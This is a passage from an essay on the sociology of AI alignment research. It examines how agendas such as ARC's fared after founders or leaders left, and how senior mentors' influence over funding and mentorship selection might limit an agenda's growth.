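Tracking individual researchers would improve the comparison, which now uses guesses about headcount. The 2024 list is available as a spreadsheet, so someone could trace each named researcher through the three years and find out who had supervised them. This would probably take a few weeks, and it would show how many of an agenda's new leaders trained inside it, how many came from other agendas, and how many were outsiders like the academics ARIA funded.

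### When a leader leaves

A leader's departure also tests how much an agenda depends on its senior researchers, because the research problem stays the same. Paul Christiano started ARC's theoretical agenda, and he and Mark Xu were the only two people listed for it in 2023. The 2024 entry listed six people, including Xu and Jacob Hilton but not Christiano, and five of the six were still listed in 2025. In autumn 2026, ARC was recruiting newcomers through MATS.

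A highly theoretical agenda therefore continued for at least two years after its founder disappeared from the list. The others seem to have kept to the same programme of explaining a network's behaviour mathematically. If Christiano's understanding had been impossible to pass on, we would expect them to have moved to different problems fairly soon. However, his agenda was much more able to survive losing its founder than Kosoy's or Wentworth's would be, because he had colleagues who had worked closely with him and it had $1.7 million in announced funding.

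Other departures are harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team had about 30 people and the promise of a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. By 2025 Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, was at Anthropic, and OpenAI had no named successor to the team. The team lost both its leaders and its employer's commitment, so we can't tell how it would have done if it had lost only one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises the same difficulty, because its leaders chose to move into policy and the organisation moved its money there too.

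The ARC case raises the possibility that senior mentors sometimes hold an agenda back by being there. ARC's entry listed more people after Christiano was no longer in it than before. This could easily be an accident of how the compilers chose names, and ARC may have hired most of those people while he was still in charge. But a respected founder could plausibly keep others out.

The most obvious way senior mentors could limit an agenda's growth is through selection. MATS consults senior people about would-be mentors, and grantmakers often ask experts about projects they might fund. Suppose five people each have a different idea for developing an agenda, and everyone choosing between them asks the agenda's founder which is best. The founder favours the idea closest to their own, so one person gets funding and the other four work on something else. Nobody has behaved badly, and the founder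 may even have picked the best idea, but the agenda has one new mentor when it could have had five. From outside, this would look like a shortage of people able to lead the work.

It would also require a different remedy. Giving the founder more time, perhaps by hiring a research manager, would not help the other four, who would need a funder willing to back them without the founder's approval. This kind of openness may partly explain the breadth of guaranteed-safe AI, since its teams share an agenda despite disagreeing about a good deal.

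A founder can be right to keep people out. If four of the five ideas rest on a misunderstanding, the founder has saved several people a wasted year, and an agenda whose concepts are still unsettled may need that protection more than it needs staff. What the people turned down did next is evidence of whether the founder was right. If they later did good work elsewhere on related questions, the agenda probably lost mentors it could have used.
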